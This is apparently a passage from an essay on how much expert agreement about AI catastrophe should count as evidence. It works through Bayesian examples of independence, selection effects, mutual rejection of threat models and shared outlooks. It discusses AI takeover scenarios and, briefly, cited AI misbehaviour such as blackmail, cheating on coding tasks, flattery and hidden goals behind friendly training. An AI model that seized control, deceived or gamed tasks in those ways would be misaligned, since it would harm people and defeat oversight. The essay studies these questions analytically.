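Their result is easiest to see with the wells, of which 50 in every 1,000 are contaminated. Suppose a laboratory finds a box of old testing kits, of which 20% work perfectly. The rest give an alarm at random on 10% of tests, whatever is in the water. If the laboratory tests a well twice with the same kit and gets two alarms, the probability of contamination rises from 5% to 57.8%. Two alarms from different kits would raise it only to 39.2%.

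This happens because a broken kit gives two alarms in a row only once in 100 times. A second alarm from the same kit is therefore strong evidence that the kit works, and if it works, the well is contaminated. A second alarm from a different kit is weaker evidence that the first kit works. Both alarms can come from working kits only if the laboratory picked two working kits from a box in which most are broken.

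Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, points out that the result depends on treating unreliable sources as random, and considers ones that are systematically biased instead. Suppose 10% of the broken kits are stuck on "alarm" and the others never give an alarm. A second test with the same kit then can't reveal a fault, just as testing more kits of a faulty brand couldn't.

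| How broken kits behave | Two alarms from the same kit | Two alarms from different kits |
|---|---|---|
| Each test gives an alarm at random | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Each kit is stuck on one result | 15.6% | 39.2% |

When broken kits get stuck, using two kits is much better. But Claveau also finds that when independence comes in degrees, more independence doesn't always mean stronger confirmation. Suppose kits come from the factory in pairs that either both work or are both broken, but each broken kit gets stuck separately. Two alarms from such a pair raise the probability to 57.8%, more than two alarms from unrelated kits, because two broken kits would rarely both be stuck on "alarm".

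People who are wrong about AI are usually more like stuck kits than random ones. If Ruth has misjudged what AI systems will want, she will probably give the same answer next year, so we would learn little by asking her again and more by asking Omar. Asking a different question, whose answer we can check, can reveal that someone is unreliable. Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but anybody in the right place can check it on the day. Similarly, anybody can check what Ruth and Omar predicted about AI systems that now exist. A good record would make their opinions worth more, though it wouldn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes.

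### Did Omar copy the conclusion?

Omar's threat model differs from Ruth's. If he had taken all his views from her, he would probably have taken her threat model too, so the difference is some evidence that he thought for himself. But he could also have learned from her that AI is dangerous, found her story of a sudden seizure implausible, and looked for a better one. His conclusion would then still come from her, even though he chose the threat model himself.

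To see how strong this evidence is, suppose an onlooker has heard Ruth's argument and puts the probability of a catastrophe at 13.6%, as in the earlier examples. The onlooker thinks there is an even chance that Omar adopts whatever conclusion Ruth reaches. If he decides for himself, he has a 60% chance of concluding that AI is dangerous when a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance when one isn't. The onlooker also thinks Omar's mechanism has a 20% chance of differing from Ruth's if he copied her conclusion, and a 60% chance if he reached it alone.

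Omar then agrees with Ruth but has a different mechanism in 28 of 100 futures with a catastrophe and in 16 of 100 futures without one. The likelihood ratio is 28/16 = 1.75. The table shows this case and the other possibilities.

| What the onlooker learns about Omar | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.6% |
| He agrees with Ruth and has the same mechanism | 15.7% |
| He agrees with Ruth (mechanism unknown) | 17.4% |
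| He agrees with Ruth but has a different mechanism | 21.6% |
| He agrees with Ruth and certainly didn't copy her | 32.1% |

A different mechanism makes Omar's agreement count for more, but for much less than if the onlooker knew that he had reached the conclusion alone. Even this increase depends on the assumption that people who copy a conclusion usually copy the mechanism too. If copiers have their own mechanism 60% of the time, like people who think for themselves, a different mechanism provides no evidence about copying, and the figure is 17.4% whatever mechanism Omar describes. If copiers have their own mechanism 90% of the time, a different one is slight evidence of copying, and the figure falls to 16.3%.

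The less favourable assumptions are plausible for researchers. It is hard to publish a paper that repeats someone else's threat model, so a young researcher who has accepted the conclusion on trust has a good reason to invent a new one. A better sign of independence would be how Omar came to his view. If he was already worried about AI before he had read or met anyone else who was, he didn't copy the conclusion, even if his mechanism happens to be the same as Ruth's. (That would still leave open whether a common outlook led both of them to it.)

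Omar might also have been persuaded by an argument of Ruth's. Barnett suggests asking how likely he was to accept her argument if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Ruth is so charismatic that Omar would have accepted either, his agreement adds no evidence. If he would have accepted a good argument 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, his agreement doubles the odds that the argument is good. The odds of a catastrophe should rise by less than that, because a good argument can have a false conclusion.

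### Who stays to hear the arguments

Even if nobody copied anyone, the people who know the arguments about AI risk best are not a random sample, because most of them chose to go on studying the subject. Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025) quotes an account of this problem from Philip Trammell's blog. People who hear an unusual claim keep looking into it only if the opening arguments impress them. After a few rounds, most of those who remain believe the claim, but this could be because the later arguments reached only people who had already accepted the earlier ones.

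Suppose the case for AI risk has five steps, each of which 80% of people would accept, and anyone who rejects a step leaves without hearing the rest. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, about 410 hear the last, and 328 accept it. A survey of those who heard the whole case would find 80% agreement. But if all 1,000 had heard every step and judged each one separately, about 33% would have accepted the whole argument. Whichever step a sceptic rejects, the believers can also truthfully tell her that four out of five people who considered her objection rejected it.

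We can also calculate how much evidence is lost. Suppose that 90% of people would accept each step if the argument were good, and 80% if it were bad. A person chosen at random accepts all five steps 59% of the time if the argument is good and 33% if it is bad, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8. A person who has already reached the last step accepts it 90% of the time if the argument is good and 80% if it is bad, so the ratio is only 1.125. Most of the information is in how many people rejected an earlier step, which nobody records.

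The simplest version of this model assumes that nobody who has accepted a step ever goes back, and defenders of the case for AI risk have a good reply to it. People who study a subject for years also meet its weaker arguments and the objections to it, and if the claim is false, many should eventually lose confidence. Those who studied for years may end up with more accurate beliefs than those who left after an hour. Some people, such as the economist Robin Hanson, have also studied the arguments at length and remained sceptical, so the filter doesn't remove all dissent.

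Sceptics answer that long study corrects mistakes only if people find the objections. Suppose there are 40 good points in favour of the claim and 200 against it. A community that mostly looks for support has found 20 of the points in favour and 4 of those against, so its members see five points in favour for every one against, although the true balance is the reverse. The sceptics say that organisations pay people to work full-time on AI risk, while most critics write an article and move on. The defenders reply that people would also see more arguments for AI risk than against it if the risk were real, and that anyone who suspects objections are missing can look for them.

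Both sides have a point, but about different readers. Someone who is willing to examine the arguments can correct for much of the selection by searching for good objections, and doesn't need to know why anybody else believes the conclusion. Someone who only looks at how many people agree can't make this correction, so for her the 80% agreement among those who have heard all the arguments is weak evidence. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* seems right that it is hard to distinguish a small group that has understood something everyone else has missed from one misled by a selection effect. A person who began as a sceptic, studied the arguments and changed her mind is better evidence than one who was worried from the start, provided we would also have heard about people who changed their minds in the other direction.

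Having several threat models affects selection in two ways. If a person leaves after hearing only Ruth's argument, her departure is weak evidence against the headline conclusion, because she has never considered Lena's. But if a person hears one threat model after another until she finds one she likes, her agreement is weaker evidence for the conclusion than if she had accepted the only one she heard. Suppose that a good argument persuades 50% of the people who hear it and a bad one persuades 30%, that the three threat models are either all good or all bad, and that people judge each argument separately. At least one of the three will then persuade 87.5% of people if the arguments are good and 65.7% if they are bad. The likelihood ratio in favour of good arguments is 1.33, compared with 1.67 for someone who heard a single argument and accepted it. People who hear all three and accept none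 are stronger evidence against the arguments than people who reject the only one they heard. They make up 12.5% of listeners if the arguments are good and 34.3% if they are bad, so finding one such person divides the odds that the arguments are good by 2.7, compared with 1.4 for someone who heard one argument and rejected it.

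## Agreeing on the conclusion while rejecting each other's reasons

Ruth, Omar and Lena expect different disasters, but that leaves open what each of them thinks of the other two. Take Ruth, who expects a single system to seize control:

- She may differ only in emphasis. She accepts that Omar's and Lena's routes are real dangers, but she thinks hers is more likely, or works on it because she knows it best.
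- She may have no opinion on the other routes, because she has only studied her own.
- She may reject the other routes, because she has considered them and thinks they won't happen.

Ruth endorses the headline conclusion in all three cases, so her signature on a public statement would look the same. But her opinion of Omar's route is evidence about that route, so an onlooker who trusts her judgement should worry more about it if she accepts it and less if she rejects it.

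It is often hard to tell which case applies. In the 2020 survey, someone who gave a scenario 5% may have rejected it, or may have thought it a real danger but smaller than the others. In public debate, people mostly give only one line of reasoning. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Speakers supported only 118 of their 1,943 conclusions, or 6.1%, with more than one chain of reasons. Perhaps most speakers had no opinion on other arguments, but podcast guests also have little reason to list every argument they accept.

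### Three experts and three routes

The following example and its numbers are invented. An onlooker considers three independent routes to catastrophe and initially gives each a 20% chance of being real, meaning that it will lead to a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. The chance that none is real is 0.8³ = 51.2%, so the chance that at least one is real is 48.8%.

She then hears from three experts, each of whom affirms a different route. Experts judge a route correctly 70% of the time, whether or not the route is real, and all their judgements are independent. An expert's "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and a "no" has a ratio of 3/7.

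If each expert is silent about the other two routes, every route has one "yes":

1. The odds that a given route is real go from 1:4 to 7:12.
2. Its probability is now 7/19, or 36.8%.
3. The chance that no route is real is (12/19)³ = 25.2%.
4. The chance that at least one is real has risen from 48.8% to 74.8%.

If each expert rejects the other two routes, every route has one "yes" and two "noes":

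1. The odds for a given route are 1/4 × 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/28.
2. Its probability is now 3/31, or 9.7%.
3. The chance that no route is real is (28/31)³ = 73.7%.
4. The chance that at least one is real has fallen from 48.8% to 26.3%.

All three experts still say that AI is dangerous, but each route has one supporter and two opponents, and the onlooker has no reason to trust the supporter more. If the experts instead all accept the three routes and differ only in emphasis, the probability of each route rises to 76.1% and the probability of at least one is 98.6%.

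A single expert who accepts one route and rejects two raises the onlooker's probability for the accepted route to 36.8% and lowers it for each of the others to 9.7%. The chance that at least one route holds is then 48.5%, almost exactly where the onlooker started. So an expert can sincerely endorse the overall conclusion and still, on balance, provide no evidence for it.

Mutual rejection weakens the case for AI risk more when there are more rival experts. With two routes and two experts who each reject the other's route, every "yes" cancels a "no", and the onlooker's probability that at least one route is real stays at 36%. With five routes and five experts who each accept one route and reject the other four, that probability falls from 67.2% to 9.3%.

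An onlooker who ends up at 26.3% may still call the risk serious. Her worry would then come from her prior, since the experts have on balance lowered her estimate.

Omar could also reject Ruth's argument without rejecting her route. He might find a mistake in her reasoning and have no view on whether a seizure of control will happen. If the experts refute one another's arguments in this way and convince the onlooker, the probability of each route returns to 20% and the total to 48.8%.

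### Reliability and independence

The table shows the chance of at least one real route when the experts are more or less reliable.

| Each expert is right | All accept every route | Silent about the others | Reject the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 60% | 84.0% | 61.5% | 37.0% |
| 70% | 98.6% | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 97.1% | 7.9% |

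The more capable experts are, the more their shared conclusion is supported by their silence about one another's arguments and weakened by their rejection of them. So someone who stresses how capable the people worried about AI are should also take seriously what those people say about one another's arguments.

An expert's silence about a route is ambiguous, because she may have considered the route and rejected it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she has examined each of the other routes, and that she would have mentioned any she found convincing. Her silence about a route then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.85, and the total is 58.5%, compared with 74.8% if silence is not counted as evidence.

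The total also depends on whether the rejections are independent. If the two people who reject a route both took that opinion from the same critic, their two "noes" count as one. Every route then has one "yes" and effectively one "no", which brings the total back to 48.8%. If there is only an even chance that the second person repeated the first, the total is 40.8%.

More generally, something other than the truth may have produced the whole pattern. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts would have given exactly these verdicts whatever the facts were.

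| | Silent about the others | Reject the others |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements | 74.8% | 26.3% |
| 10% chance that the verdicts were fixed in advance | 57.4% | 48.4% |

Both figures move towards the prior, but the figure for experts who reject each other's reasons moves much further. Three experts who judge all three routes independently would produce this exact pattern only about one time in 450, so seeing it raises the onlooker's probability that the verdicts were fixed from 10% to 98%. If the experts say nothing about each other's reasons, that probability rises only to 67%, because three independent experts would all say "yes" about one time in 18.

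Researchers who have built a career on one threat model do have a motive to dismiss its competitors, so this correction is not far-fetched. But it only rescues the prior. If rivalry explains why Ruth rejects Omar's route, it may also explain why she accepts her own, and then her opinion provides no evidence either way. (The correction is smaller if the onlooker chose these three experts because they disagreed so neatly.)

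### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Groups that must give reasons for their decisions know this problem well. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can bear the loss. Of three workers, one doubts that the danger is serious, one doubts that the guard would work and one doubts that everyone can bear the loss. All three therefore vote against buying the guard, even though each condition has the support of two of them.

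A group that votes on the conclusion will keep its pay rise, and a group that votes on the reasons will give it up. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma. They point out that it can also arise when a conclusion needs only one of several premises, as with the routes to catastrophe:

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control | Deliberate attack | Is AI dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
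| Ruth | yes | no | no | yes |
| Omar | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lena | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

If these three are the only ways AI could be dangerous, a group that adopted the whole bottom row would believe that AI is dangerous while rejecting every way it could be.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises is clearly better for a group that wants to reach the truth without any mistakes along the way. It is usually better even for a group that only wants the right answer, but in some cases voting on the conclusion is more reliable.

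In the three-expert example, as usual, voting on each route works better than voting on the headline conclusion. If each expert judges all three routes, the group is right about whether any danger exists 68.0% of the time with the first method and 60.4% with the second. Voting on the conclusion does worse because each expert has three chances to raise a false alarm. When no route is real, an expert accepts at least one with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%, and all three experts endorse the conclusion 28.4% of the time.

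So experts can agree by accident on "at least one of these" more easily than it looks. An onlooker who hears only that all three experts accept this claim should raise her probability for it from 48.8% to 69.1%. If she then learns that each expert accepts one route and rejects the other two, she should lower it to 26.3%.

### Spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist Philippe Mongin argues that agreement of this kind can fail to justify a decision. He imagines a poor country with old traditions and a proposal for a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to sweep away the old way of life, which it considers backward. The rest value the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin says that an international organization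 should not fund the bridge on the basis of this unanimity, which he calls spurious because people agree on the option but not on the reasons for it. In his view, the conflicting reasons leave the observer without a verdict, rather than showing that the bridge is a bad idea.

The two groups in his example disagree about values as well as facts. Disputes about AI catastrophe seem to be mainly about facts, at least between optimists and pessimists. Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements on existential risk to their roots, about two thirds of which were causal claims or forecasts and 11% of which were about values. They did not compare pessimists with one another.

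Another of Mongin's examples involves only beliefs. Two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and neither sees the other's ball. Most of the balls are black. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%, since the other ball was probably black too. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even, although the average of the two answers is 10%.

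This example, like the synergy between two people at 60%, shows that an observer needs to know the evidence behind a probability. But here the combined evidence supports the opposite of what both people say. Mongin adds that the two would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, since each could then work out what the other had drawn.

Ruth, Omar and Lena have heard one another's answers and haven't changed their minds. Perhaps each thinks the other two are poor judges, or perhaps each has another reason to think AI is dangerous, one that would hold even if all three threat models were wrong.

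### Evidence that belongs to no mechanism

That further reason is the best defence of agreement between people who reject one another's mechanisms, because a person can have good evidence that something will go wrong without knowing how. A bank may refuse to lend to a restaurant because most restaurants in that street have failed, even though its staff disagree about whether the rent, the menu or the parking will be to blame. For AI, the further reason could be Ngo's argument about more intelligent entities taking control from humans. Ruth could accept it and still think Omar is wrong about gradual loss of control and Lena is wrong about weapons.

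Whether this agreement counts for more depends on where the evidence comes from. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes two people considering an investment that succeeds only if two independent events both happen. One gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%, so both put the chance of success at 9%. But if they average their opinions on each event, each event gets 50% and the chance of success becomes 25%. Averaging can also lower a shared estimate of danger. If two researchers give these probabilities to two independent routes to catastrophe, each puts the chance of at least one at 91%, but averaging by route gives 75%.

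Some ways of combining the opinions, such as averaging the final answers, keep the group at 9% instead of moving it to 25%. Nehring argues that when people judge the premises separately and derive the conclusion from them, their judgments of the premises contain all their information, so their unanimous conclusion deserves no extra weight. This would not hold if one of them also knew how similar investments had turned out, because that would be evidence about success that did not come from either event.

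We can add a fourth possibility to the three-expert example, that AI causes a catastrophe by some route nobody has described. If it also starts at 20%, the prior chance that at least one route is real is 59.0%. Suppose the experts still reject one another's routes but may have general evidence for the fourth possibility.

| General evidence | Chance of at least one real route |
|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
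| All three rely on one argument, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 46.4% |
| Each has a separate argument, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 60.0% |

The reply fully offsets the rejections only if the experts' general evidence is separate or they share a strong argument. A single shared argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 to bring the total back to 59%. The onlooker could learn such an argument from any one of the experts, and would then gain little from hearing that the other two accept it too.

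The catastrophe must also happen by some route. If Ruth believes that only the three routes described are possible, and rejects two of them, her general evidence can only support her own. Omar's and Lena's rejection of that route still counts against it. The reply therefore works better for people who say "probably not like that, but somehow" than for people who are sure of the details.

One could test whether Ruth has general evidence by asking how worried she would be if someone refuted her threat model. If she would stop worrying, she has no general evidence. If she would still be nearly as worried, she should be able to say why, because a person with only a vague sense of danger would give the same answer.

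### Christiano, Yudkowsky and a book

A well-known disagreement among people worried about AI dates from June 2022, when Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists about 19 points of agreement and an even greater number of disagreements, most of them stated without argument.

Christiano accepts the main conclusion. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He also agrees that there may be little time between weak systems and very strong ones, that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and that people would be very unlikely to keep control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running.

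But he rejects much of Yudkowsky's story. He thinks a single failure is very unlikely to lead to rapid doom through nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules). By the time any AI could do that, he expects other systems to have killed people in more ordinary ways or to have greatly advanced research. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, without crossing a crucial threshold. He also thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments before the first attempt that really matters. Overall, he thinks Yudkowsky raises good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

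Both men accept the same route but reject particular steps in each other's version of it. How much their agreement counts for depends on how finely we divide the routes. If we treat AI takeover as one route with a prior of 20%, and two experts who are right 70% of the time both affirm it, its probability rises to 57.6%. If we divide it into a sudden version and a gradual version, and each man affirms one and rejects the other, their opinions cancel out and the total probability of takeover stays at 20%.

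The first count seems closer to the truth, since almost any takeover would require much of what Christiano accepts. His list is therefore some evidence for a takeover, and evidence against the sudden version and Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Christiano differs in emphasis on other dangers. He says an AI takeover is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies, which doesn't imply that the second danger is unreal.

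The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book that puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% rejects the book's near-certainty but still gives some probability to the book's route to catastrophe. It gives more to other routes, perhaps 8%. Someone who counts both the book and the reply as support for "AI is a serious risk" is right if "serious" means above 5%. But the reply is evidence against the claim that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

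### Acting together without agreeing why

Agreement can be useful even when it adds no evidence. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people with different principles who have to settle a case often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on anything more fundamental. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He sees this as an important source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect. Two legislators can vote for the same speed limit although one wants to reduce injuries and the other thinks drivers have a duty not to endanger people.

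People can also agree while leaving the particulars open. Sunstein, quoted in the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), gives the example of people who know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. The Center for AI Safety's statement is an agreement of this second type, since it leaves the mechanism open.

Ruth, Omar and Lena could go further and support a particular law, such as one requiring outside experts to test AI systems before release. Ruth might hope the tests would find systems that seek power. Lena might hope they would find systems that can help build weapons, and Omar might hope they would keep people involved in decisions. None of them has to accept the others' reasons. Their combined support may be enough to pass the law, but it doesn't strengthen any of their reasons.

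Nehring makes a similar distinction between two kinds of group decision. When investors risk their own money, there is a strong case for following their unanimous verdict, even if their combined reasons point the other way. Trustees who invest for a child have no stake of their own, so their opinions matter only as information, and it may be right to go against their unanimous verdict. An onlooker who wants to know how dangerous AI is should treat the three experts like trustees.

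She may still want to join their coalition. Suppose she puts the risk at 26.3% because the experts reject one another's routes. A measure that halved the chance of every route would lower her estimate to 13.8%, and all three experts would expect it to help. A measure that eliminated only the takeover route would lower her estimate to 18.4%, but Omar and Lena would consider it a waste of effort.

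## The charge that a shared outlook comes first

Ruth, Omar and Lena reject one another's arguments and still agree that AI is dangerous. Some critics say this is because all three started with a shared outlook, a general attitude or intuition that AI is dangerous, and each then found an argument to suit it. If so, the variety of their threat models adds no weight to their agreement, because they would have reached the same conclusion whichever arguments they found.

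No single critic makes the whole charge, but it can be assembled from several:

1. People imagined machines displacing humanity long before anyone knew how modern AI would work.
2. So technical facts about AI are not what mainly convinces people that a catastrophe is likely.
3. What convinces them is a general outlook.
4. People with this outlook would believe in the danger whether or not it was real.
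5. So their agreement is no evidence of danger, however many arguments they give.

The first three steps come from an online discussion of a Victorian novelist. The fourth is close to a complaint that two well-known pessimists hold a theory nobody can test. The fifth follows from the fourth, for the same reason that agreement from a guru's followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own view.

### A warning from 1879

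*AI Doomerism in 1879* (Gross, 2025) reproduces a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and sorts the good from the bad. He imagines later machines that draw correct conclusions, find true premises, and finally repair and reproduce themselves. The human race, already diminished for lack of anything to do, would then die out through natural selection. His friend Trost answers that machines are extensions of the human body and need people to build them, feed them and read their results.

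A commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879* saw a tension between this chapter and the claim that fear of AI rests on a technical understanding of today's systems. The commenter argued that if somebody could state the core concern in 1879, most believers probably think doom is likely for abstract or philosophical reasons, perhaps a feeling that artificial life is bad by default and biological life good. The argument was about the belief that doom is more than 50% likely, and the commenter accepted the weaker claim that AI might be dangerous.

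Eliot's chapter supports only the first step. Theophrastus never says that his vision is likely. When Trost asks whose premises these are, Theophrastus replies that they are "flying about in the air with other germs" and that nobody really holds them. His vision also resembles only one of the three threat models, Omar's. No machine in the chapter seizes power, and nobody uses one to build a weapon.

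The second step doesn't follow from the first. Another commenter pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without understanding aerodynamics. The Wright brothers could still have technical reasons to expect their aeroplane to fly. An old idea can have a modest probability that later evidence raises or lowers. The critic gave two examples. If someone put the risk at 5% on abstract grounds and at 95% after seeing deep learning (the method behind current AI systems), her odds would have risen from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361, and her conviction would come mainly from deep learning. If she was already at 95% before deep learning, none of her conviction would come from it. So the second step can be true of some people and false of others.

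The charge does seem true of some prominent people. One of the critic's opponents said that Yudkowsky and others formed their views 10 to 20 years ago and haven't changed them much. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says the basic story dates mostly from 2005–2008 and appears in roughly the first two thirds of the book.

Even for them, the third step is too quick, because an argument can be untechnical without being a mere attitude. One commenter wrote that if someone warns you of a flood, you care how sure they are of its direction and whether they know the local terrain, and much less about their knowledge of hydrodynamics. Also, the fact that people could hold a view on intuition doesn't mean they do. Plenty of people in 1879 must have felt sure that machines would always be obedient tools, but that doesn't show that every modern optimist relies on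 the same feeling.

### Worldviews and untestable theories

In a Vox essay called *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel compares the debate to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit but never like both at once. She felt drawn to the view in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and then to that of writers who regard AI as a normal technology. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, can usually weigh an argument against its counterargument, but she found it hard to consider these two views together and took this as a clue that they were worldviews. She uses the word for a combination of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. Because these parts interlock, a reader may not notice that one of them is faulty.

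Despite the title, her comparison applies to both camps. It is also weak evidence about where either view came from, since a reader could have the same difficulty with two theories that people had built up carefully from observations. And her portrait of Yudkowsky fits the charge badly. He began by wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and changed his mind after studying the subject. He still thinks that people could in principle align a superintelligence with human values, and that it would be desirable because it could help humanity settle elsewhere before the Sun dies. A person with a prior dislike of artificial minds would hardly have started there. (An outlook that he acquired later could still have kept him from changing his mind again.)

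The best support for the fourth step is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. (This Barnett is not the philosopher who wrote *Belief Dependence*.) Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange goals, which would lead them to kill everyone once they were powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems. When chatbots behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained them to seem friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone in the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

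If a theory and its rivals give every observation so far the same probability, then each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so anyone who is confident in the theory must have got that confidence from something other than the observations. But the essay also argues that the observations count against the theory. It presents millions of friendly conversations as evidence against hidden murderous goals, and argues that six kinds of bad behaviour cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery, look human rather than alien. If that is right, the theory does make predictions, and the evidence so far counts against them.

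The complaint is then about how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to evidence, which is hard to judge from outside. Suppose friendly chatbots have a probability of 90% under their theory and 99% under the rival theory. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so someone who was 95% sure of their theory should be 94.5% sure after seeing friendly chatbots. An onlooker could easily mistake such a small change for a refusal to change at all.

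In a reply to Barnett and colleagues, one commenter said that the dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, so we can learn little from its absence now. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that if believers are wrong, they will not learn it from experience for some time. The essay is about two people, though, and Omar and Lena could accept all of it.

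Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for a common outlook more widely, by reading 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for their unstated assumptions. Many of the papers compare AI with humans as if the two were competitors, a habit the reviewers trace to Alan Turing's imitation game. A considerable proportion connect loss of control with AI becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous. This is some evidence of a shared picture, but the reviewers also call the literature fragmented, and they found the papers by searching for phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". Without a similar review of reassuring papers, we can't tell whether the picture makes people worry, since optimists might also think of AI as a competitor but expect humans to win.

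### Three geocentrists and three heliocentrists

People can reach the same false belief by separate routes. Hudson imagines interviewing three people in the 16th century who believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. One has faith in the Catholic Church. Another is not persuaded by the Church but thinks that Copernicus argued badly for putting the Sun at the centre. The third has no interest in the Church and has never read Copernicus, but was convinced by reading the ancient astronomer Ptolemy.

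All three are wrong, though not foolish. One relies on a tradition with broad expert support, one reads a controversial new book critically, and one studies a work scholars had long accepted. Hudson thinks methods like these could well be right more often than chance.

The obvious reply is that the geocentrists weren't independent, because the Church dominated intellectual life and may have influenced all of them. Against this, Hudson imagines three people today who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun. One has read Copernicus, one is convinced by Galileo's telescope observations, and one trusts a renowned professor of astronomy. Their society takes heliocentrism for granted, just as the geocentrists' society took geocentrism for granted. If a dominant opinion makes the geocentrists' agreement worthless, it should do the same to the agreement of these three, which seems sound. Hudson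 adds that a critic has to show that the dominant opinion actually influenced the people who agree, because people can notice such pressure and allow for it.

That is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who says an outlook explains agreement about AI. But Hudson's comparison leaves out a difference between the two societies. Unlike the Church's teaching, modern astronomers' teaching depends on measurements of the Earth's motion, so they would probably have found out if the Earth stood still. What matters, then, is whether the common cause would have been different if the conclusion were false.

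Agreement is less informative when it has a common cause, even a reliable one. Someone who already knows what astronomers think learns almost nothing from the three modern believers. Similarly, if most people who worry about AI share an outlook, an onlooker should ask how good that outlook is and give less weight to how many arguments they have found for it.

### Ten people who all agree

A simple model shows how much a possible outlook reduces the value of agreement. Its numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an outlook makes everyone in a group say that AI is a serious risk, whatever the truth. Otherwise they judge independently, and each says so with a probability of 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it is not. If *n* people all agree, their agreement has this likelihood ratio:

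likelihood ratio = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ)

The table compares this case with two others.

| People who all agree | No outlook | 10% chance of an outlook | 50% chance of an outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.79 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 81 | 7.61 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 729 | 7.49 | 1.73 |
| 10 | over 3 billion | 4.14 | 1.35 |

If there is a 50% chance that people share an outlook that makes them always agree, one person's agreement raises the probability that the risk is real from 5% to 8.3%. A second person's agreement raises it to 8.6%, but a third's lowers it to 8.3%, and after ten people agree it is 6.6%. Unanimity becomes weaker evidence as the group grows because ten independent people would all recognise a real risk only 35% of the time, while ten people who share the outlook would always agree. After hearing all ten agree, an onlooker should be 98% sure that they share the outlook.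 Gunn and colleagues described this effect in 2016, using examples such as a group of witnesses who all identify the same suspect.

The decline depends on the assumption that independent people sometimes miss a real risk. If they never did, the ratio would keep rising towards 2 as the group grew.

Real groups are rarely unanimous, and in this model some dissent helps. Suppose the outlook is a little weaker, so each person it influences agrees 95% of the time.

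| Number who agree, out of ten | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 3.60 |
| 7 | 6.47 |

The case is about four times as strong with three dissenters as with unanimity, because dissent is hard to explain if everyone had the same outlook. But the dissenters must be people the outlook would otherwise have influenced, so a critic who has never had anything to do with the group doesn't count. Ruth's disagreements with Omar about mechanism don't count either, since both of them still say yes.

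The model also assumes that the outlook is equally likely whether or not the risk is real. Defenders can reply that an intuition may reflect evidence. People might be uneasy about machines smarter than themselves because they know what happened to other animals as humans spread. If the outlook has a 60% chance of arising when the risk is real and a 40% chance when it is not, the agreement of ten people has a ratio of 1.85 instead of 1.35, and the ratio approaches 1.5 as the group grows.

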